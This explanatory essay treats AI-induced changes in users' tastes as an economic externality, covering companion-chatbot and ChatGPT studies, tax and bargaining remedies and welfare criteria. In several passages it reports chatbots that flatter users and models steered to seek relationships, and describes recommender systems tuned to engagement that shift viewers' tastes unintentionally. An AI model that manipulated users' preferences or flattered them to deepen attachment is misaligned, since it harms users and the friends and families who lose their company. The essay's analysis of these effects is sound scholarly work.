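# Pricing and regulating preference change as an economic externality of AI products

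## What does it mean to call a change in tastes an externality?

In economics, an externality is an effect of a transaction on someone's welfare that the price doesn't reflect. For example, a factory's smoke may dirty the neighbours' washing without the damage being included in the price of the factory's goods. Some economists and legal scholars now apply the idea to AI products, which can change what their users want without that change being reflected in the price. These products include recommender feeds, general assistants such as ChatGPT, and companion chatbots, which their makers design or market for friendship, romance or emotional support. If the comparison with smoke holds, the usual remedies for smoke might also suit AI products, including taxes, disclosure duties, liability and bans. Whether it holds depends on what has changed in the user and who ends up worse off.

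### A month of daily conversations

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, measured such a change. Working with OpenAI, they followed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose a human to talk to about personal issues, and separately whether they would choose an AI. The share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%, while the share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%.

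Shi and colleagues also randomly assigned participants a type of topic to discuss. Among those given personal topics, the share choosing a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Among those given impersonal topics, it barely changed, from 83.1% to 81.6%. Random assignment makes it hard to attribute this gap to some people drifting towards AI anyway. Still, most participants preferred a human at the end, and the researchers recorded what people said they would choose, not whom they later contacted.

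These people were using ordinary ChatGPT, which is typical. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose products. A policy covering only apps sold as companions would miss most of this use.

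### New taste, new fact, habit or weak will

Preference change here means a lasting change in how a person ranks options. If a participant says at the start of a month that she wants to confide in a friend, and at the end that she wants to confide in ChatGPT, her ranking of the two may not have changed.

She may have learned something. In laboratory experiments by the same team, people spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Those who got the AI rated its emotional support well above what they had expected, whichever partner they had asked for. Afterwards, 70.1% of them chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. Perhaps our participant always wanted the most patient listener available and has now learned that it is the chatbot. If so, her tastes haven't changed and she is probably better off. *Beyond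 Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes roughly this distinction, saying that learning leaves a person better informed, whereas a genuine change of values leaves her preferences no better informed than before. A rough test is to ask what she would have chosen on day one if she had known everything about the chatbot that she knows on day 28. The before-and-after percentages don't show this, so an unknown part of the shift is learning.

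Habit formation means that using a product today tends to raise demand for it tomorrow. It is one of several ways a person's ranking of options can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) repeats a list from older work that also includes satiation, conditioning, maturation and social influence. Economists call preferences endogenous when they depend on past consumption, products or institutions. But a habit can also form without changing how a person ranks friends and chatbots. Our participant may open the app every evening out of routine and gladly close it when a friend rings.

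A self-control problem, by contrast, is a gap between how much people plan to use a product and how much they actually use it. In this case she still prefers her friend to the app and plans to call, but opens the app instead. She will also complain about it, which someone whose tastes have changed has no reason to do.

Some of the best evidence that people are increasingly drawn to AI looks more like evidence of habit or weak self-control than of a new taste. Kirk and colleagues adjusted the internal activations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less relationship-seeking, and had each participant talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, users found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the aloof ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Users' sadness at parting from the AI nevertheless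 rose over the month, and it rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions also left people about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. About 23% of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less, whereas someone who had simply acquired a taste for AI company would presumably like it more.

### Smoke, taxes and bargains

*What Are Externalities?* (Helbling 2010) describes externalities as sizeable indirect effects on people "not directly involved in the transactions". Suppose a factory earns $60 on its first tonne of output, $50 on the second, and so on down to $10 on the sixth. Each tonne does $25 of damage to a laundry next door. Left alone, the factory makes all six tonnes, because each one earns it something. It gains $210, the laundry loses $150, and the two together are $60 ahead. If the factory stopped at four tonnes, they would be $80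 ahead ($180 less $100), because the fifth and sixth tonnes each earn less than the damage they do.

A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is a tax equal to the uncounted harm done by one more unit of an activity. At $25 a tonne, the factory keeps the first four tonnes and drops the last two without anyone ordering it to. The tax office has to know that an extra tonne does $25 of uncounted harm, but it doesn't have to know the factory's profits.

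In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Ronald Coase (1960) objected to blaming one party in a case like this. He argued that the harm is reciprocal because protecting the laundry harms the factory, so the question is which of them should be allowed to harm the other. If the law lets the factory smoke, the laundry can pay it between $20 and $25 to give up the fifth tonne, and may be able to pay less for the sixth. If the law protects the laundry, the factory can buy permission for the first four tonnes but won't find it worthwhile to buy more. Output is four tonnes either way, and only the direction of payment differs. Galiani, in *AI at Your Side*, works through Coase's example of a rancher whose cattle trample a farmer's crops, where the herd also ends up the same size whoever holds the right. The result requires clear property rights and low bargaining costs, conditions that the IMF's *Externalities*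 also lists.

Applying a Coasean bargain to chatbots would mean deciding who owns the right to shape a user's tastes. If users owned it, a company would have to buy their permission. If the company owned it, users who wanted a product that left their attachments alone would pay extra. Either way, the harm would be reciprocal in Coase's sense, because restraining the chatbot takes companionship away from people who enjoy it, some of whom have little other companionship. But users seldom know what they would be selling, and their friends, who also have something at stake, take no part in the bargain.

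A deeper difference from the laundry case is that a taste-changing product can change how large its victim would say the harm is. Smoke doesn't change how much the laundry cares about clean sheets, so the $25 stays fixed while the parties bargain.

### Who bears the cost

In the companion case the costs fall on quite different people, and the textbook definition covers only some of them.

| Who bears it | Cost in the companion case | Textbook externality? |
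|---|---|---|
| The user now | Fee, time, attention | No, these are terms of the deal |
| The user later | Less enjoyment of human company | No, this is an internality |
| Friends, partners, family | Lost company and support | Yes |
| Other firms | Lost custom | Mostly no, the loss works through the market |
| The public | Weaker social networks | Yes, if the effect is real |

Most of the argument about changed tastes concerns the second row, internalities. An internality is a cost that a person's choice imposes on them later and that they fail to take into account. *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) introduces it as a "within-person externality" and gives the example of someone with free hamburgers and free caviar. Caviar becomes less enjoyable if eaten often. Someone who thought ahead would ration it to keep enjoying it, but a person who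 compares only today's pleasures will eat it until it is no better than hamburger.

Their model comes down to one condition. In simplified form, a person goes on consuming until

b + μf = p

where b is the benefit of one more unit now, f is the change that this unit causes in later enjoyment (negative for caviar), p is the price, and μ is the weight the person gives to the later effect. With μ = 1 the person takes full account of it; with μ = 0 the person ignores it. A tax that made the careless consumer behave like the careful one would equal the neglected part of the damage, −(1 − μ)f. That is Pigou's rule with a later self in the place of the laundry. It also shows what a regulator would need to know: how much a product damages later enjoyment, and how much of the damage users already allow for.

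Herrnstein and colleagues also give an example closer to the companion case. A workaholic neglects family and friends, which makes time with them less rewarding and work more attractive by comparison. The pull towards work therefore grows stronger as the habit does more harm.

Friends and family are outside the contract, so a loss to them clearly fits the definition of an externality. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Living with AI Companions* that when users turn their attention to a chatbot, the people around them lose company and support as well. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At follow-up, heavier users spent less time with other people in person. This correlation may arise because lonely people use chatbots more.

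An experiment gives stronger evidence of the lost contact. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stay off AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group reported meeting more people in person and feeling slightly less lonely (by a tenth of a standard deviation). Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have typed into an AI assistant. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, so this looks like displacement. They asked other people because the tool was gone, and a change in tastes isn't needed to explain the result.

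Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found something like the reverse. Participants discussed personal problems with a chatbot for three weeks. Those who used a sycophantic chatbot, which tends to flatter users and support what they already think, ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than users of a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent no less time with other people. The clearest evidence of lost contact, meanwhile, comes without evidence of changed tastes. It is plausible that changes in users' tastes create an externality that reaches their friends, but the evidence is still rather thin.

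The textbook definition of an externality also covers many ordinary changes in people's lives. People who take up marathon running or fall in love see less of their friends, and few would tax them for it. Meeting the definition is a reason to examine a cost, but it does not seem to be a sufficient reason to correct it.

Other firms, such as bars or therapists' practices, may lose customers to a chatbot. The economist Jean-Jacques Laffont's definition of an externality, which the Cato Institute quotes, excludes effects that work through the price system, as lost sales normally do. Economists can usually dismiss such losses because customers have moved to something they like better. That argument is weaker if the chatbot changed what customers like, because it is then less clear that they gained, but the rival's loss is still an ordinary commercial one.

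Harms to the public are the most speculative. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a widespread move from human company to AI could weaken social capital, the networks and trust that hold communities together, but they didn't measure this. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with relationship-seeking AI raised people's belief that AI systems are conscious by about 5 points out of 100. Such beliefs could affect later political debates about AI.

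### The objection that users agreed to it

If the greatest harm falls on the user, "externality" seems the wrong word. The American Institute for Economic Research's *What, Exactly, Are Negative Externalities?* quotes George Stigler's definition of an externality as an effect "upon a person who was not a party to the decision". Chatbot users are parties to the decision, because they choose the product, can see roughly what it does, and can stop using it. A user who disliked the likely effect on their friendships would refuse the product or pay less for it, so the price would reflect that effect.

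This objection succeeds wherever users foresee the change, and people often do. Herrnstein and colleagues point out that many people avoid drugs for fear of addiction, and that some fast during the day to enjoy dinner more. People also pay to change their tastes, for instance by taking a music appreciation course.

The argument for calling a change in tastes an externality starts from cases in which users don't foresee the change. Suppose a month of a companion chatbot is worth $30 to a user and costs $20, but will later reduce the user's enjoyment of time with friends by $15. Unaware of the later loss, the user buys the month expecting to gain $10 and ends up losing $5. The user could have refused but saw no reason to.

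There is some evidence that foresight fails in this way. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of Reddit discussions in which people had mostly stumbled into AI emotional support while using an assistant for something else. Kirk and colleagues conclude that ratings from short interactions, the kind developers use in training, overstate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour later. People can miss delayed effects even in simple settings. In an experiment that Herrnstein and colleagues describe, 17 people earned two cents each time they pressed either of two keys. The wait after one key was always two seconds shorter than after the other, but frequent use of that key lengthened the wait after both. The best strategy was never to press it, but all 17 people pressed it at least once. Over 40% pressed it at least nine times out of ten, which yields about two thirds of the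 possible earnings. They had little time to learn and weren't told the rule, so the experiment shows that the mistake arises easily but doesn't measure how common it is with chatbots.

Better information would answer the part of the reply about failed foresight, but not the second part, which is that the product changes the preferences by which users judge it. A user who values the harm of losing interest in friends at $15 before subscribing may value it at nothing afterwards, when they no longer miss them. The same facts then justify a tax of $15 or no tax, depending on which valuation counts. Choosing between the valuations requires a welfare criterion (a rule that says which preferences or outcomes count when judging whether someone is better off), which the definition of an externality doesn't provide.

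The disagreement is partly about how to define an externality. Some economists have defined external harm by consent, so that a person who took part in a decision without fully consenting to it can still suffer external harm. By that definition, a user who agreed to use a chat service, but not to a change in their attachments, may qualify. On Stigler's reading, the same user has an internality that the company helped to cause. The label matters little as long as it doesn't hide how this harm differs from the harm done by smoke. Asking the victim is a fair way to start measuring the harm from smoke, but it may not be for a change in tastes.

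### How AI researchers use the word

AI researchers adopted the word "externality" early and rather loosely. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) wrote, "An externality of behavior change is preference change." Their main example was the recommender system, which learns from clicks and viewing time and which companies tune to produce more of both. People come to like what they have repeatedly done, so a system tuned only to change what users click may also change what they want, and then learn from the altered clicks.

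By "externality" Franklin and colleagues seem to mean a by-product that designers ignore. They don't say who bears a cost or what price is missing. They define preference very broadly, as any conscious or automatic process that produces a sense of liking or disliking, including habits and passing emotions as well as settled rankings. Their more lasting contribution may be two further concepts. Meta-preferences are preferences about one's own preferences, as when someone wishes they cared less about status. Preference-change preferences are about how one's preferences change. For example, a person might welcome a new taste acquired through study but resent the same taste if an app had instilled it unnoticed. These concepts let Franklin and colleagues separate permissible change from manipulation without treating every change as damage.

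Economists writing about AI have used the term more strictly. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) finds an externality wherever an AI system affects others without their agreement and without compensation. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) brings preference formation into the first welfare theorem, which holds that under certain conditions a competitive market reaches an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. The theorem takes people's preferences as given. Perrier turns this assumption into an explicit condition that no one may manipulate another's beliefs or preference formation unless prices compensate for it or rules govern it. He imagines a firm that sells a service and also runs a technology that reshapes its customers' preferences. The market for the service can clear at a low price while the technology leaves customers worse off.

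Perrier calls an unpriced effect of this kind an autonomy externality. "Manipulation externality" is a more specific name for one that works by altering how another person's preferences are formed. He treats the firm and the customer as separate entities, so harm to a paying customer counts as an externality, which avoids Stigler's test. He proves only that the theorem no longer guarantees an efficient outcome when the condition fails, and the outcome could still be efficient. His corrective price would match the effect of the firm's action on the customer's welfare, so it presupposes a measure of welfare that stays fixed as preferences change.

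The idea is not yet part of mainstream work on AI taxes. The survey *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) opens with a list of AI's main social harms. The list covers water and electricity prices, lost jobs, environmental damage, misinformation, bias, privacy, security and catastrophic risk, but not changed tastes.

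## By whose preferences is a change in preferences good or bad?

A change in a user's preferences may be a loss by her old preferences and a gain by her new ones, so a regulator who wants to tax the change needs a way to choose which preferences to judge it by.

Suppose a user who once spent Friday evenings with friends, at no cost, now spends them with a companion app that charges $5 an evening. The table uses invented figures to show what each kind of evening is worth to her in dollars, judged by her tastes before she tried the app and by her tastes now. How much real products change people's tastes is a separate, empirical question.

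| | By her old tastes | By her new tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Evening with friends | 20 | 10 |
| Evening with the app | 8 | 16 |
| Evening with the app, less the $5 fee | 3 | 11 |
| Gain or loss from switching | −17 | +1 |

Switching costs her $17 an evening by her old tastes, and that loss could justify a tax on the app. By her new tastes she gains $1, so there is no harm to tax and perhaps a case for a small subsidy. A $2 tax would send her back to her friends, because the app would then be worth $9 to her after fee and tax, against $10 for an evening with them. That would leave her $17 better off if her old tastes count, or $1 worse off if her new ones do.

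Counting the company's gain still doesn't show whether the change is good or bad. If an extra evening costs the company nothing to provide, the whole fee is a gain to the company, and the total for user and company is −$12 by one set of her tastes and +$6 by the other. Her friends' loss should be subtracted from both totals, but it could be larger or smaller than $6, so the second total could end up negative or positive.

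### Are acquired wants worth less?

One response is to discount the new tastes because the product created them. John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that producers in rich countries create many of the wants they satisfy, partly through advertising, and he called this the dependence effect. If a want wouldn't exist without the product, satisfying it is poor evidence that the product does any good. On this view, the $16 the user now gets from an evening with the app should count for little.

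Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961) that people acquire nearly all their wants from others, beyond basics such as food and shelter. Hardly anyone would want novels if nobody had written any, and that doesn't make literature unimportant. He added that each producer is only one influence among many and can't determine what people want. His point about novels is hard to answer, since the user also acquired her taste for evenings with her friends from those friends. His point about producers seems weaker for a product that talks to each user every day and adapts to her replies than it was for 1950s billboards.

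Hayek's reply leaves room for a narrower claim, that some ways of acquiring a want discredit it. Steedman argues in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics* that once there is more than one set of preferences, it matters how each came about. He cites the philosopher Roger Crisp, who holds that people strongly desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason. People may be glad that a film or a sermon persuaded them, but persuasive advertising can treat them merely as a means. This argument seems right, but a regulator can't use it to measure the harm, and a manipulated user might still have ended up better off.

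### Comparing a person with her earlier self

Another response is to compare how well off the user was with how well off she is now, each by her tastes at the time. John Harsanyi, who wrote about the welfare economics of variable tastes in the 1950s, thought that people can make such comparisons, as they do when they compare two people by imagining having each one's circumstances and tastes. On this approach, the user seems to have lost $9 an evening, going from $20 to $11.

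The figure is less reliable than it looks because dollar values measure how much of other things she would give up for an evening, given her tastes at the time, rather than how satisfied she is. The $20 under her old tastes and the $11 under her new ones may therefore not be on the same scale. Even with a common scale, a product that made people easy to please would count as a great benefit, though many people would refuse to become content with less.

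Carl Christian von Weizsäcker tried to avoid the common scale. From 1971 onwards, he compared two situations by asking whether a person could get from one to the other by a series of steps, each of which she would prefer when she took it. He showed that if people's tastes lean towards whatever they currently have, such steps never lead back to where they started, so they can serve as a measure of improvement. Konc, Mattauch and Stern (2022), in *For climate economics, preferences can and should be treated as endogenous*, count this among several precise methods for judging welfare when tastes change, and note that the methods lead to different conclusions.

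In the example, the user wouldn't switch from friends to the app (20 against 3), and once she had switched, she wouldn't switch back (11 against 10), so neither situation counts as an improvement on the other. That might change if she moved in smaller steps. She could try the app free on a night when her friends are busy, then on a night when only one of them is around, with her tastes changing a little each time. If she welcomed every step, the app would count as an improvement. But a company could design the steps to lead her to a situation she would have refused at the start, and the method gives no grounds for objecting.

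In 1976, Robert Pollak showed that, under fairly restrictive conditions, the purchases that people with habits eventually settle into look as though they came from a single stable set of long-run preferences. He warned against using those preferences to judge welfare. A regulator who finds that users settle at five evenings a week with the app learns where the habit stops growing, but not whether users are better off at that level.

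In the early 1970s, Herbert Gintis made the more radical argument that if economic institutions form people's preferences, satisfying those preferences can't justify the institutions. He thought economists should look instead at how institutions develop people's capacities. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) makes a similar proposal for advanced AI, because an AI system could become very good at satisfying wants it had helped to induce. Ruan would judge the system by whether it adds to people's lasting capabilities to live well. By that standard, the app would be harmful if it weakened the user's ability to make and keep friends, even if she enjoyed it very much. But somebody would have to decide which capabilities matter, and a user who knows what she has given up could fairly ask why their list should override her judgement.

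### If tastes never really change

The problem would disappear if the user's tastes had not changed. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), Stigler and Becker proposed that economists treat tastes as stable and explain changes in behaviour by prices, incomes and skills. On their account, people use goods, time and know-how to produce the things they ultimately want, such as health or the enjoyment of music. Someone who listens to a lot of music may seem to have acquired a new taste, but on this account she has become more skilled at enjoying it.

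On this view, the user in the example has wanted companionship all along. She has learned how to get it from the app. Meanwhile, she has lost some of her skill at talking to friends, so an evening with them is now worth only $10 to her. Because her tastes haven't changed, the $20 and $11 are on the same scale, and she is $9 an evening worse off. Either she foresaw this and got something in return, such as easier evenings early on, or she didn't foresee it and suffered an internality.

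An economist can redescribe almost any change of taste as a change in skill or in some hidden price. This is useful because it replaces the question of whose tastes count with one about foresight, which is easier to study. But it also makes it hard to say what evidence would show that tastes had changed. The redescription also seems strained in some cases, such as religious conversion.

### Judging advertising by both sets of tastes

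Economists have argued over these questions most thoroughly about advertising. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) sorts their theories into three views. On the persuasive view, advertising changes people's tastes. On the informative view, people learn from advertising what is for sale and at what price. On the complementary view, tastes stay fixed and advertising makes the product more rewarding, for example by adding to its prestige.

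Braithwaite (1928) judged persuasive advertising by the tastes people had before they saw it. In *Advertising and Welfare* (1978), Dixit and Norman allowed either the old tastes or the new ones as the standard, as long as the same standard applied with and without the advertising. They also counted the firm's profits as part of welfare. They concluded that in a wide range of plausible cases firms advertise too much by either standard.

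A numerical example shows how both standards can condemn the same campaign. A monopolist makes a product for $5 a unit and sells 100 units at $10 each. A campaign adds $2 to what buyers would pay for any given unit, and the firm now does best by selling 120 units at $11. Before the cost of the campaign, its profit rises by $220:

- $100 of this is the extra dollar that buyers pay on the 100 units they were already buying. It is a transfer from them to the firm, so society gains nothing.
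- The other $120 is the firm's margin on the 20 extra units. By the old tastes these units are worth $190 to buyers, and they cost $100 to make, so society gains $90. By the new tastes they are worth $230, so society gains $130.

The campaign is therefore profitable for the firm if it costs less than $220, but it benefits society only if it costs less than $90 judged by the old tastes, or less than $130 judged by the new. If it costs $150, the firm gains $70 but society loses by either standard.

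For a small campaign the gap between the two standards nearly vanishes. As Bagwell sets out the argument, the effect on welfare by either standard is then roughly

ΔW ≈ ΔΠ − Q·ΔP

where ΔΠ is the change in profit after paying for the campaign, Q is the quantity sold beforehand and ΔP is the rise in price. The firm counts the higher price on its existing sales as a gain, and society doesn't.

The approach fails for the app user. Her tastes have changed a lot and she has switched to a quite different option, so the two standards give very different results. Switching is a $17 loss by one standard and a $1 gain by the other, so a regulator who acts only when both agree has no basis for acting. Steedman notes more generally that one can hope the two rankings match, but they may not.

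Dixit and Norman's argument also fits many AI products poorly, because in it the trouble with advertising comes from the higher price. Many AI products are free, or charge a flat fee that needn't rise as users grow attached. If ΔP is zero, the formula implies that any small change in tastes that is profitable for the company is also good for society. Alston, Chalfant and Piggott (1997), in *Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, call it unsatisfactory that advertising affects consumers only through prices in this approach. In the example, the user's evenings with friends have fallen in value from $20 to $10, and neither standard counts that fall, because each uses a single set of tastes throughout.

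Critics at the time raised two other problems. *Advertising and Welfare* (Shapiro 1980), a comment on the original article, showed that the result judged by the new tastes fails when there is more than one consumer. Suppose Ben buys a product, and an advertisement then makes Ann want it enough to outbid him. Judged by the new tastes, Ann should have had it from the start, so moving it from Ben to Ann is a benefit of the advertising. Dixit and Norman had left such benefits out.

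Alston and colleagues report an earlier exchange. In their comment *Advertising and Welfare*, Fisher and McGowan (1979) objected that people may care about the advertising itself. A drinker may get more pleasure from the same soft drink because of its advertising, and a comparison that holds tastes fixed misses the extra pleasure. In their reply, Dixit and Norman (1979) accepted that the real issue was whether people have preferences about advertising or advertising merely shifts their preferences among goods. Economists have mostly used the criticism to defend advertising, but it can also support a finding of harm. If the app's influence itself affects the user's welfare, then it has made her friends less enjoyable, and she may well be worse off than her new tastes suggest.

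Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy developed the idea in 1993 by treating advertisements as goods, or as bads, within a fixed set of preferences, which allows economists to value them in the ordinary way. For instance, if broadcasters have to offer free programmes to get people to sit through advertisements, viewers presumably find the advertisements a nuisance. This kind of evidence is mostly missing for a companion app. The user can't buy the conversation without the influence, so there is no price from which to infer what she would have paid to avoid it. Her choice between the app and her friends reveals only how she compares them after the app has influenced her preferences.

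### Choices, opportunities and second thoughts

Behavioural economists met a similar problem when they found that people's choices depend on how the options are presented. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) proposed a cautious rule under which option x is better for a person than option y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances. The user chose her friends over the app before she tried it and the app over her friends afterwards, so by this rule neither is better.

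The rule lets a regulator exclude choices that a person made while misunderstanding her options. This breaks the tie in favor of friends if the regulator excludes what she chose after months of flattery, and in favor of the app if the regulator excludes what she chose before she knew what the app was like. The result depends mostly on which choices the regulator excludes, and the rule gives only limited help in deciding that.

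Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, start from the fact that people sometimes decide what sort of person to become. In their model, people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences, and they weigh future outcomes partly by their current worldview and partly by the one they expect to have. In a simplified version, suppose the user puts weight w on her future tastes and 1 − w on her present ones. She would accept the switch to the app if

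w × 1 − (1 − w) × 17 > 0

which requires w to be more than 17/18, or about 94%. Some people may come close to this when they enter a monastery or have a child. Most people downloading an app probably don't. Still, the theory is mainly an account of how people choose, and the app's user may never have faced the choice it describes. She took up an app and her tastes followed.

Robert Sugden, in *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), would judge a change by people's options rather than their preferences. On his view, it is good for people to have more options, however unstable their tastes, because a responsible person treats her past and future choices as her own. The app adds an option and its user can still see her friends, so it does her no harm by this criterion. This avoids disputes about whose tastes count, but a product that preserved all of people's options while removing their desire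 to use any of them would also pass. The app could still count as harmful if the user's friends stopped inviting her or switched to apps themselves, because she would then have lost an option.

A regulator can also consult the user's meta-preferences, which are her views of her own tastes. The legal scholar Porat, in *Changing People's Preferences by the State and the Law*, gives the example of Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens but also wanted to survive, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. If the user prefers the app but wishes she didn't, she is worse off by a standard she holds now, and the regulator need not appeal to tastes she has abandoned. Such conflicts are common. Porat cites a study in which 68% of employees said they saved less than they thought ideal.

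This may be the easiest criterion to use, since a survey can ask people whether they want the preferences they have. It is easy to say that one ought to save more or see more of one's friends, so the answers may overstate the conflict between the preferences people have and the ones they want. Surveys may also miss the worst cases. A chatbot that makes a user fond of it might also make her pleased to be fond of it, and then she would report no conflict. Asking people before they start using the product would partly avoid this, though they would know less about what they were judging.

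### What Perrier proves about manipulation

None of these criteria says what becomes of the standard case for markets when companies can change tastes. Perrier's two 2026 papers take up that question through the two welfare theorems. Besides ruling out manipulation that nobody compensates or regulates, his paper on the first theorem sets other conditions for a competitive market to be efficient. Among them:

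- There is a fixed rule about whose welfare counts.
- Every right that affects welfare has a price, an owner or legal protection.
- AI agents that buy on someone's behalf serve that person's interests, or the cost of their failing to do so enters the price.

Perrier proves that the conditions are sufficient by applying the textbook argument to bundles that contain rights as well as goods. Anything a person would prefer to what she buys must cost more than she can spend. An alternative that made someone better off and nobody worse off would therefore cost more in total than the economy's resources are worth, so it isn't feasible.

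To defend the measure of welfare that the proof takes for granted, Perrier assumes that satisfying an induced preference isn't equivalent to satisfying one a person formed for herself. This is close to Galbraith's claim, and Hayek's objection applies to it. The theorem doesn't answer that objection, so a reader who agrees with Hayek can accept the proof without accepting that the app's user has lost anything.

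The second welfare theorem holds that a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade, if preferences and production are suitably well behaved. In his paper on this theorem, Perrier represents a person's preference formation as a function, Φ, that turns her history into a ranking of options. He defines a manipulation externality as a channel through which someone else's action replaces her Φ with a different one. Such an externality threatens the theorem if it changes which affordable options she prefers to the planned outcome and nobody has anticipated the shift, priced it, compensated her for it or governed it by assigning rights. A change that comes from her own learning or from public information does not threaten the theorem, so the term covers much less than preference change in general.

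The argument depends on when the company changes the user's tastes. Suppose the government announces prices and transfers under which she will spend Fridays with her friends. By her old tastes, nothing else she can afford is better. The government pays the transfers, and the company then changes her tastes before she makes her plans. By her new tastes, the app is better by $1, so she buys it and the planned outcome doesn't come about. Perrier proves this failure in general. It arises because prices that lead to a choice under one set of tastes needn't lead to the same choice under another.

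The definition is less suited to measuring harm. If the company had reduced the value of an evening with friends to only $12, the user would still have spent it with them, since the app was worth $11. Perrier would count the change as benign because it leaves the plan intact, even though her Fridays are worth $8 less to her. He also tests the plan against the tastes she had when the government announced it. That is a reasonable way to find out whether the plan survives, but it doesn't show that her old tastes are the right measure of her welfare.

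Perrier lists seven conditions for the second theorem, including a ban on unpriced manipulation, a stable rule for which preferences count when an AI agent has several, and a way to check whether the planned outcome came about. He shows that the standard proof needs all seven, but acknowledges that a different kind of proof might not need them all.

One of the seven concerns what Perrier calls non-fungible autonomy rights. A right is non-fungible if no gain or loss of goods would make its holder indifferent between keeping the right as it is and having it altered. He proves that if an efficient outcome depends on such a right, and no rule assigns or protects it, prices and transfers alone can't produce that outcome. Without a rule protecting the right, a company couldn't make up for violating it by paying its users, and a government couldn't do so by taxing the company and giving them the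 money.

Perrier assumes that people have rights like this over their own tastes, but offers no evidence that they do. The example at the start of this section rests on the opposite assumption, that a payment of $17 an evening would exactly make up for the switch, judged by the user's old tastes. Surveys do find people who refuse to trade at any price. *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law* (Sunstein 1993) describes a study in which people would pay $3.78 on average to reduce the risk from an insecticide, yet 77% said they wouldn't buy the insecticide at any price if the risk rose by the same amount. Refusing every price is easier in a survey than in a shop, so this is only weak evidence that non-fungible rights exist.

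### A state that corrects tastes also shapes them

A government that chooses a criterion and acts on it may change tastes too. Sunstein argues that a government can't avoid this, because the law has to give each right to somebody and people tend to value a thing more once they have it. In one survey, hunters would pay an average of $247 to prevent the loss of a duck habitat but wanted at least $1,044 to accept it. In an experiment, 89% of people given a mug refused to swap it for a chocolate bar, and only 10% of those given the chocolate would swap it for a mug. People who could choose either one split fairly evenly.

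If something similar holds for the right to shape a user's tastes, users would demand more to give it up than they would pay to acquire it. The size of the harm would then depend on who owned the right, even before any product had changed anyone's tastes. Sunstein concludes that a government can't simply find out what people prefer and act on it, because some preferences don't exist until it has acted. He concedes that some explanations of these findings, such as bargaining tactics, involve no change in preferences, but doubts that they fully account for the findings.

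Taxes can change tastes as well as behaviour. In simulations by Konc and colleagues, a carbon tax was 38% more effective when people could pick up tastes from their peers. A tax on companion apps might similarly restore some of the appeal of evenings out, because more people would be available for them. That change could count as a benefit of the tax or as the kind of interference the tax was meant to stop.

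A post by Resources for the Future, an American research institute, illustrates the problem with judging a policy by preferences that the policy itself changes. Suppose that a factory emits 100 tons of a pollutant and that, given people's preferences, the best level is 60. The government gets emissions down to 60 by making people care more about the environment. But because they now care more, the best level falls to 40, and another round of persuasion may lower it to 25. The government could equally have made people care less, until 100 tons was the best level. If a government can adjust preferences freely, it can make any target look right. Similarly, a company that can change its users' tastes can raise the value they put on its product until they have no complaint.

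Porat sets out four objections to governments deliberately changing preferences. Doing so infringes people's freedom to form their own tastes, governments may abuse the power, they should stay neutral between ideas of the good life, and they can't be sure the new preferences will leave people better off. He thinks these objections lose force in several kinds of case. One that bears on AI products is where sellers have already shaped tastes for profit, so the state would be reversing someone else's influence. Konc and colleagues similarly argue that if a society refuses to debate how preferences form, special interests may shape them instead. Both arguments are a fair answer to the claim that doing nothing is neutral, but they don't show that the state would do any better. An industry that can influence its users may also be able to lobby the government.

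In the other case, the state prevents a preference from forming and leaves existing ones alone. In the example, the user has only her old tastes before she first opens the app, and by those the switch is a loss of $17. A rule that takes effect then doesn't take away anything she prefers, as it would once she had switched. Acting early therefore overrides less of what people want, although it would also block changes they are later glad of, such as a taste for opera. Asking for informed consent in advance might separate some of these changes from unwelcome ones, but it wouldn't help with someone who has used companion apps since childhood and has no earlier tastes to go back to.

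## How far do AI products change what people want?

In trials so far, chatbots have moved people's stated preferences by roughly 5 to 10 points out of 100 after a month of regular use. That is a smaller change than in the hypothetical example of the user who gave up Fridays with her friends. Hardly any of the trials checked whether the change lasted after people stopped using the chatbots.

### How a system can shift tastes without anyone intending it

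Suppose a video app can show a user the mix he already likes, which he watches for 60 minutes a day, or 1,800 minutes over a 30-day month. It can instead push a genre that it has far more of. He then watches only 40 minutes a day for the first five days, but acquires the taste and watches 75 minutes a day for the other 25, for a total of 2,075 minutes. A system trained on each day's viewing will keep showing the mix, but one trained on the month's total may end up pushing the genre if it happens to try it and the total rises. This can happen without anyone asking for his tastes to change, and without the system representing tastes at all.

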